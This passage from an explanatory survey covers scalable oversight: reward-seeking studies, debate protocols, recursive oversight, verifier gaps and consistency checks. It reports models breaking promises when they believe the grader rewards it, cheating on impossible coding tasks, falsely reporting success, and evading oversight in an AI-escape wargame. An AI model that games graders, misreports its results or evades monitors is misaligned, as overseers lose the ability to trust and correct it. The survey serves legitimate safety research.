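In all these experiments, the researchers had the answers to the hard questions, withheld them during training, and used them afterwards to measure how well the model had done. An overseer who can't grade task ten has no such answers. The difficulty of a task is also a poor guide to whether anyone can grade it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be extremely hard to find, but a computer could check each step if it were written as a formal proof. A model may take seconds to write a page of advice on whether an experiment was well designed, and experts may still disagree about whether the advice is right.

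Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, separate the two properties. They call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, and *fuzzy* otherwise. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. More graders or more careful averaging would not help with these tasks, because the graders tend to make the same mistakes.

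| | People can check the result | People judge the result badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to attempt** | a school maths problem | a brief opinion on whether a safety test is relevant |
| **Hard to attempt** | a computer-checked proof | a full assessment of whether a new AI system is safe |

Hase, Sun, Kordi and their colleagues all studied the left-hand column. People who hope for easy-to-hard generalisation usually need it to extend to the right-hand column too, and a model's results in the left-hand column may not predict its results there.

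### Models that learn to please the grader

Training rewards whatever the grader approves of. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Both kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model only seeks the grader's approval. If models with and without that motive would both pass every task the grader can judge correctly, the developer should still put the chance at 20 percent after the model passes 1,000 of those tasks. Only observing the model in a situation where the two kinds would act differently can change that estimate.

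Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such situations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any AI system behaved, so the models could not simply copy an example.

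The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then can't finish its coding task without breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
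|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, the late version's behavior again depended far more on what it believed about the grader.

The same trend appeared in choices that have nothing to do with honesty, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later versions were better at absorbing the documents.

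Passing an honesty test would therefore have been weak evidence that the late version was honest in general. When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 percent of the time, and an overseer who saw only those results would have had no reason to expect the 87 percent.

The evidence comes from only one training run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. These versions also lacked the safety training that publicly used models receive. Most importantly for our question, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed the grader wanted, but did not measure what it does when no grader can tell good work from bad. They argue that a reward-seeker's behaviour in such cases is no longer tied to what its developers intend, which is plausible but still a prediction.

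If the prediction is right, spot checks won't reveal the problem. Suppose people can check 900 of a model's 1,000 tasks, and the model works honestly on those but cuts corners on half of the other 100. An overseer who checks 299 tasks drawn at random from the 900 will find nothing wrong. The usual calculation then gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the tasks are bad, but it applies only to the 900, and 5 percent of all 1,000 are bad.

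### When nobody can grade the real task

Bowkis and colleagues consider the plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making their successors safe, where these problems matter a great deal. Developers might want a model to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. Since they can't easily grade such designs, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can grade, and hope that the skill carries over. But if the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, the model learns to predict the results of flawed tests, and the developers can't discover this by grading its designs.

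Models' success at other fuzzy tasks, such as writing, is weak evidence that skill will carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can recognise good writing, even though it has no exact definition, and have given models plenty of feedback on it, so models could have learned to write well without generalising to tasks that people judge badly.

Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find. Rewarding work that human reviewers approve of removes the kinds of mistake they catch but leaves the kinds they miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. The testers could count these cases because they knew the tasks had no honest solution, but on an open research question, reviewers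 might mistake a false report of success for a discovery.

A large amount of evidence doesn't help much if it all depends on the same assumption. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all depend on a single assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false. An overseer who uses good results on a thousand easy tasks to predict behaviour on hard ones has the same problem, because every prediction assumes that the training carries over.

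Developers could try to move up in small steps, with each generation of AI systems helping to align a slightly more capable one. The results from Kordi and colleagues give this some support, since training carried over best between neighbouring levels. But errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps has an independent 95 percent chance of going right, all ten go right only about 60 percent of the time. Nobody will notice which step failed unless somebody can grade the work at each new level.

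### The case for optimism

Hase and colleagues believe that a model already has the knowledge relevant to hard tasks. If so, a modest amount of training on easy tasks may be enough to make it use that knowledge everywhere, and it wouldn't have to learn honesty or good judgement from scratch on every hard task. They conclude that supervising advanced systems may be easier than people had thought.

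A related problem is *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a weak model supplies imperfect labels for training a stronger one, much as people might have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The usual score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of work with small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave the problem to AI agents that proposed ideas and ran their own experiments, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

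This is strong evidence that imperfect supervision can work better than its first results suggest. But the agents could improve so quickly because every attempt was scored against known answers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extends the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests can measure, and warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

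Reward-seeking can also be measured. Højmark and colleagues detected it without grading any tasks that people judge badly, and found much more of it in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, that model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points before the training. Developers could run the same measurement during training and investigate when the figure rises.

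Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to test generalisation to tasks that a supervisor can't judge. Developers would choose tasks that experts can grade but other people can't, let non-experts supervise the model, and have the experts grade the results. They could also use research questions that scientists answered only after the model's training data ends. Either way, the developers would learn how often a model misleads a supervisor who can't tell good work from bad.

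## Can a judge check part of the work and trust the rest?

If developers can't count on training carrying over from easy tasks to hard ones, they can try to make the hard ones gradable. Many proposals rely on two ordering assumptions. One is that judging an answer is easier than producing it, so an overseer can grade work they could not have done. The other is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, so if two AI systems argue in front of an overseer, the honest one should win.

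Some tasks fit both assumptions. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour, and one repeated digit proves a solution wrong. But neither assumption has to hold for every task, so overseers need evidence that both hold for the work they are judging.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking isn't always easier for language models than generating. In 2024, West and colleagues called the possibility that a model can create something it does not understand the "generative AI paradox". A related fault, *generator-validator inconsistency*, occurs when a model gives an answer and then rejects it when asked to check it. GPT-4o did this with its own unrhymed verse in tests by Mancoridis and colleagues. Such a contradiction proves that the model made a mistake in either answering or checking, but one case can't show which it does better.

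Later studies mostly found that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could supply them. GPT 5.4 showed the same gap on basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. Part of this gap comes from the question format, since random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the right score.

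Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. By these figures, GPT 5.4 would accept only the correct score 70 percent of the time, only the wrong one 2 percent of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases. A model's checking can also lag behind its answering. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one.

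*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a reward model built from a language model's own output probabilities can accurately recognise correct answers while being almost unable to generate them.

The evidence that models judge steps in long proofs better than they write them is weaker than it first looks. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to olympiad-level problems, and accepted 58 percent of the steps. Each model then judged its own solutions, and on nearly every problem it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a model that approved every step without checking would get equal scores for judging and writing, because it would agree with the experts on exactly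 the steps that were right.

Weaker checkers came close to doing this. Pandit and colleagues' published averages imply that Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44 percent of the wrong steps and GPT-4.1 only about 14 percent. GPT-5 did much better, averaging 87 percent accuracy when correct and wrong steps were weighted equally.

The mistakes of stronger models are also harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong maths answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. On hard maths problems, more capable checkers did little better, and accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which makes judging an answer no easier than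 producing one. When they rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39 percent of the time.

An overseer can measure how often such failures lose a right answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) compares how often a model produces at least one right answer in several attempts with how often a checker selects a right one. If the attempts include a right answer for 90 percent of problems but the checker selects one for only 70 percent, then on 20 percent of problems the model produced a right answer that the checker failed to select.

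Human judges can struggle too. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described an OpenAI experiment with a critic model trained to point out bugs in code. The critic missed fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, but the people who used it were not clearly better at telling working code from faulty code. In another experiment, people had 45 seconds to judge each of a model's solutions to school maths problems. Their accuracy fell as OpenAI trained the model only to get answers right, but rose when the training also rewarded solutions that a small model could check. This second method drew out less of the model's problem-solving ability, so developers may have to give up some performance to keep answers easy to check.

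### A debate in which the judge reads one branch

When a judge can't assess an answer alone, a second AI system can look for flaws in the answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue in front of a human judge, who decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes.

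Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. The judge can add and has time to test one number but not all 16. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
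|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 up to 8, then 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 up to 12, then 1 | 9 to 12 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 up to 10, then 1 | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge confirms that each pair of counts adds up, then sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and Bob wins. The judge has tested only one of the 16 numbers. Irving and colleagues use the same method for ranges too long for anyone to count. For the first trillion numbers, the debate would take about 40 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

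If Alice's total is wrong and her two counts add up to it, at least one of the counts must be wrong. This follows from arithmetic and holds at every level of the tree. But the judge also makes an assumption about Bob's behaviour, that he will choose a half that contains an error.

Now suppose the one number the judge tests is as Alice described it, so she survives Bob's challenge. The judge still hasn't checked the other 15 numbers, but has reason to trust them because Bob wanted to win and would have chosen a branch with an error if he had known of one.

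How much trust this justifies depends on how good Bob is at finding errors. Suppose the judge starts with a 50 percent chance that Alice's total is wrong. If Bob would find an error 99 percent of the time, his failure to find one lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If only one number is misdescribed and Bob picks branches at random, he would find it one time in 16. His failure then lowers the chance only to about 48 percent, even though the judge may read exactly the same debate as in the first case.

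Irving and colleagues rest their debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. They prove that if the claim is true and both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fast calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

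Their only experiment supported the claim in a simple setting. A program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent when two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and the dishonest one had to commit to a wrong digit in advance. Without that commitment, the honest side won only 74.4 percent of the time.

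Most questions that people care about are less tidy. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing between Alaska and Bali for a holiday. Bali seems better until one debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, because each debater argues only the point most likely to decide the matter. Irving and colleagues worry that people may judge such arguments by what they already believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) also shows that a correct verdict on the question under debate doesn't control what else the judge may learn from the debaters' choice of true statements.

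### When nobody can find the error

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which people took all the roles. They found that a false answer could often rest on a long argument whose error was very hard to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

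Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding them. Suppose a debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor RSA-2048, which is far harder than showing that it isn't prime. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, but they could not find a way to distinguish the physics arguments from honest ones.

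In these cases, exposing a false claim is harder than defending it. The honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and an opponent could say the same about a sound argument. The judge can then do little better than check steps at random.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for random checks to find a single error, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many errors. If one bad step in a 1,000-step argument is enough to make the conclusion false, the judge must check 950 steps for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If the conclusion is false only when at least 100 steps are bad, 29 checks are enough to find one with the same probability. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

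### Later debate protocols

One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 100, a polynomial such as *n*² gives 10,000 steps, while the exponential 2ⁿ gives about 10³⁰.

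The judge would need to read very little of this argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a calculation with *s* logical operations, the judge needs to read only log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. If Alice writes out about a million operations, Bob uses 20 bits to identify the one he disputes, and the judge reads three more to check its two inputs and its result. But the proof doesn't limit the work of finding the error, because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

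Writing out the whole argument can also be impossible. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument may be short when written in steps an AI system can follow, but too long for the system to produce in steps people can follow. A debate about such a problem can explore only part of the argument, so finding the right part is again difficult.

*Prover-estimator debate*, first proposed in 2025, changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim, and Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's probability is.

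Suppose Alice's argument rests on ten smaller claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. In the original form of debate, Bob would have to pick one and would be right one time in ten. Now he can give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true claim, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points, so she earns little. If she repeats this with ten more claims in the next round, he will probably be off by only one point. Bob can therefore win without knowing where the error is.

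The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that an honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low average reward with computing power comparable to the prover's. The computation required still rises steeply with the number of smaller claims per round. By the formula in the proof, going from two claims to ten multiplies it by about 80 million, so each round has to use only a few claims.

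Honest provers can also lose, and are sure to do well only if their argument is *stable*. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each smaller claim is given at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρε* of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so *ρ* is 4. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps to be right, *ρ* is 100, and a 1 percent doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. A prover with only unstable arguments will lose on average, even if the conclusion is true. This makes the method safer, but also less useful because the judge has to do without some correct answers.

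The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and later joined as authors. The corrected theorem shows that good strategies exist, but only experiments can show whether training leads real models to adopt them.

### When each checked model helps check the next

In *recursive oversight*, people check a model, use it to help check a more capable one, and repeat this with each new generation. The hope, as Leike describes it, is that if evaluating work is easier than doing it, evaluating an assistant that helps with the evaluation should be easier still.

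Errors can build up along the chain. Suppose each new model has a 20 percent chance of being untrustworthy, and a trustworthy checker approves every trustworthy model and rejects 90 percent of untrustworthy ones. Out of 100 new models, the checker approves 80 trustworthy ones and two untrustworthy ones, so an approved model has a 97.6 percent chance of being trustworthy. After five generations, the chance that every approved model was trustworthy is 88 percent.

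This assumes that checkers keep up with the models they check. If the share of untrustworthy models they catch falls from 90 percent to 80, 70, 60 and then 50, the chance after five generations is only 70 percent. The developers would see five approvals in both cases.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or detect an opponent. They rated every model in both roles with *Elo* scores, the system used in chess, which give

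chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

They expected each curve to be flat at both ends, because a small improvement doesn't help a model that is too weak to understand a game or one that already plays perfectly. They assumed that skill rises in a straight line between these points. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this pattern, but results from the oversight games were more mixed.

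| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success with a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia (find the hidden opponent) | rises faster than the opponent's | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate (choose the right side) | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code (find a hidden fault in a program) | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
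| Wargames (stop a fictional AI from escaping) | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks best but is close to chance, since a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, but on the fourth, the curves for both judges and debaters were mostly flat. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did better because they more often wrote programs that worked. The hidden faults in their working programs were no harder to detect than those of weaker opponents.

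Engels and colleagues calculated the percentages in the last column for a chain of oversight that nobody ran. They tested single steps, extended the fitted lines without an upper plateau, and multiplied together the chances of success at each step. They then chose the number of steps that gave the best result.

Their formula also shows when a chain helps. Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. The table compares a game that favours neither side with one that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when both sides have equal general ability.

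| Number of steps | Gap in general ability at each step | All steps succeed, no advantage | All steps succeed, 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 0.1% | 37% |

Adding steps only adds chances to fail unless the checker has an advantage. With that advantage, two steps are better than one, but eight are worse. Recursive oversight therefore works only if checking is easier than getting past the checker, by enough to make up for the extra steps.

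The multiplication also assumes that steps fail independently. Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on one another, which could make the errors larger or smaller. The opponents in their experiments were also ordinary models told to play a part, so the ratings may not apply to a model that developers had accidentally trained to evade oversight.

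## What do consistency checks show when no one knows the right answer?

Debate and recursive oversight work only if somebody can eventually recognise a mistake, which is sometimes impossible. For example, no grandmaster knows whether a superhuman chess program is right to give White a 62 percent chance of winning, and nobody can grade a forecast about 2040 until then. An overseer can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other, using an ordering or another relation that the true answers must satisfy.

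In the World Cup example from the first section, the overseer can even calculate a minimum error. Argentina can't be more likely to win the tournament than to survive the group stage. If a forecaster gives 50 percent for winning and 40 percent for surviving, the errors in the two forecasts must add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 5 or more.

Programmers have used this idea, called *metamorphic testing*, since the 1990s. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 40 degrees can still test a calculator by checking that it gives the same value for 140 degrees. Fluri and colleagues applied the method to chess, forecasting and court decisions, where right answers are unknown or disputed.

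### Contradictions in superhuman chess

The program Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. Fluri and colleagues altered positions in ways that should leave the rating almost the same, then counted how often it changed by more than a tiny amount.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moves by more than 0.05 | Rating moves by more than 0.5 |
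|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate.

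Leela became more consistent when it searched further ahead, but the improvement was slow. With eight times as much search, the share of recommended moves that shifted the rating by more than 0.05 fell from 19.5 to 6.5 percent. Shifts above 0.25 became about 6.6 times rarer. If the trend continued, making shifts above 0.05 a hundred times rarer would take about 6,000 times as much search.

Fluri and colleagues then searched for contradictions. Their program started with 1,000 random boards, kept those whose rating changed most when rotated, and moved or exchanged pieces to create new ones. Of the 50,000 positions it tested, 0.09 percent had rating changes above 0.75, nine times the rate in a random sample. In two repeat runs, the rates were 0.08 and 0.2 percent. Spot checks would therefore have greatly understated what a determined opponent could find.

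Playing strength is also a poor guide to consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of another program, Stockfish, until each played about as well as Leela. In the version with a neural network, the rating changed by more than 0.25 after Stockfish's recommended move in 5.1 percent of positions, compared with 1.6 percent in the version with handwritten rules. The handwritten version needed about 50 times as much search to reach that strength, which probably explains the difference. With equal search, it was no more consistent overall.

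### Bail and human rights

In the bail experiment, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and ten altered versions of each, with more or fewer past crimes or a more or less serious charge. In 78 cases (5 percent), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The ordering rests on the principle of justice that committing more crimes should not help a suspect, which logic alone doesn't require but few people would reject. The contradiction doesn't show whether the model should have granted bail for both records or denied it for both.

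They also tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, along with 7 percent of its "violation" predictions.

### Measuring contradictions between forecasts

The forecasting experiment used 380 questions and two OpenAI models. The probabilities a model gives for an event and its opposite should add up to 100 percent, but GPT-3.5-turbo's were off by more than 20 points in 52.6 percent of cases, compared with 10.9 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, which requires that *P*(A given B) × *P*(B) equal *P*(B given A) × *P*(A). It strongly violated the rule in 58.8 percent of cases, compared with 68.6 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. Fluri and colleagues also repeated identical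 questions and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong contradictions between answers to reworded questions.

Betting provides the common unit needed to compare different checks. Suppose our forecaster will trade at the stated odds. A bettor buys a contract for 40 cents that pays a dollar if Argentina survives the group stage, and sells one for 50 cents that pays a dollar if Argentina wins the tournament. The bettor keeps at least 10 cents whatever happens, because Argentina can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows a Dutch book exactly when no set of probabilities fits all the forecasts.

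Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a version of this profit to score ten checks. Their measure gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 100 percent. Forecasts of 50 percent for an event and 60 percent for its opposite score 0.01. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent score almost six times as much, although both totals are ten points away from 100 percent. This makes sense because if the 89 percent is right, the other forecast should be 11 percent, which is 11 times as high as the 1 percent given.

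By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, was often inconsistent. On questions from prediction markets, 58 percent of its pairs of forecasts for an event and its opposite were at least as inconsistent as the 50 and 60 percent pair. When one event implied the other, 27 percent of its pairs were at least that inconsistent.

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Across the forecasters they tested, violations of one rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on market questions, meaning that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite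 must add up to 1, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles, where less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. An overseer who picked the wrong check could therefore prefer the less accurate forecaster.

### Better forecasters in 2026

AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of AI systems trailed a team of professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) remarks that such systems now understand that probabilities add up to 100 percent.

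That is true of the best models on simple checks, but harder checks still expose contradictions. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on situations with a hidden cause. Suppose a model puts the chance that a news source is careful at 70 percent. It gives a claim from that source a 90 percent chance of being true if the source is careful, and 40 percent if the source is careless. It should therefore give the claim a 75 percent chance overall (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one calculated from its other answers.

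The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same larger average gap, but for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording of the question, so averaging several wordings would reduce them. Many of Gemini's gaps persisted in every wording.

Because Potash's questions had exact answers, they also show how well consistency predicts accuracy. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors. Gemini's most inconsistent answers had about four times the average error of its consistent ones. The gaps are therefore useful for deciding which answers to examine. But even answers that passed almost perfectly were off by an average equivalent to roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for a probability near 50 percent.

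Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found much greater variation between models. They asked 15 models about 14 related events, such as whether a share price would rise sharply the next day, with each question in a separate conversation. They then measured the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. To make the forecasts consistent, at least one would have to move by this amount, and none would have to move further. In the World Cup example it is 5 points. The average ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

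Measured inconsistency also depends on how the overseer asks the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) likewise reports excellent results for most models on two simple checks that compare the possible outcomes of one event. A model that sees related questions together can adjust its numbers to be consistent, so an overseer who wants to know how it answers ordinary users should ask the questions separately. Inconsistency rose significantly when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70 percent, and other irrelevant remarks raised it by as much as an order of magnitude.

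### Making the answers agree

An overseer who finds a contradiction can remove it, for example by moving both World Cup forecasts to 45 percent. This reduces the pair's total squared error whatever the outcome.

| Result for Argentina | Total squared error at 50% and 40% | Total squared error at 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the tournament | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Survives the group stage but doesn't win | 0.610 | 0.505 |
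| Goes out in the group stage | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The guarantee covers only the total error, so the error of a single forecast can still rise. If Argentina goes out early, the error of the group-stage forecast rises from 0.16 to about 0.20. The adjustment also adds no information about football, so if the true chance of surviving the group stage was 85 percent, the new forecast is still 40 percentage points too low.

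A contradiction between forecasts shows that something is wrong, but working out what requires the evidence behind each forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to repair inconsistent forecasts from GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. Adjusting the numbers to be consistent removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. A language model without special training also removed every contradiction, but its forecasts were 4.0 percent worse than the originals. The best results came from a small model trained to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together, which improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent and reduced contradictions by 82 to 90 percent. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7 percent.

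Fixing one kind of contradiction can make another worse. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering, strong contradictions between its answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent. Those between its answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8 to 68.6 percent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model's contradictions fell by 15 percent overall after training on the outcomes of real events, but those between answers to opposite questions rose by 46 percent.

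Training a model to pass consistency checks also makes passing them weaker evidence of accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used, including those that compare a question with its opposite or with a rewording. When they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, neither its accuracy nor its results on other checks reliably improved.

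### Scores that fill in missing comparisons

Many judgements, such as which of two essays is better, can't be checked against a later outcome. Overseers then often ask a person or a model to compare answers in pairs. Comparing every pair among 20 answers takes 190 comparisons, so overseers usually make fewer and assume *transitivity*, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C.

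The *Bradley–Terry model* turns this assumption into numbers. It gives each item a score *s*, and

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

This is the Rasch curve from the section on capability scores, with a rival in place of a task. Elo ratings, which Engels and colleagues used for overseers, are the same scores on a different scale.

Under this model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C two times out of three, they are 2 to 1. A's odds of beating C are then 6 to 1, or an 86 percent chance, even if nobody has compared A with C.

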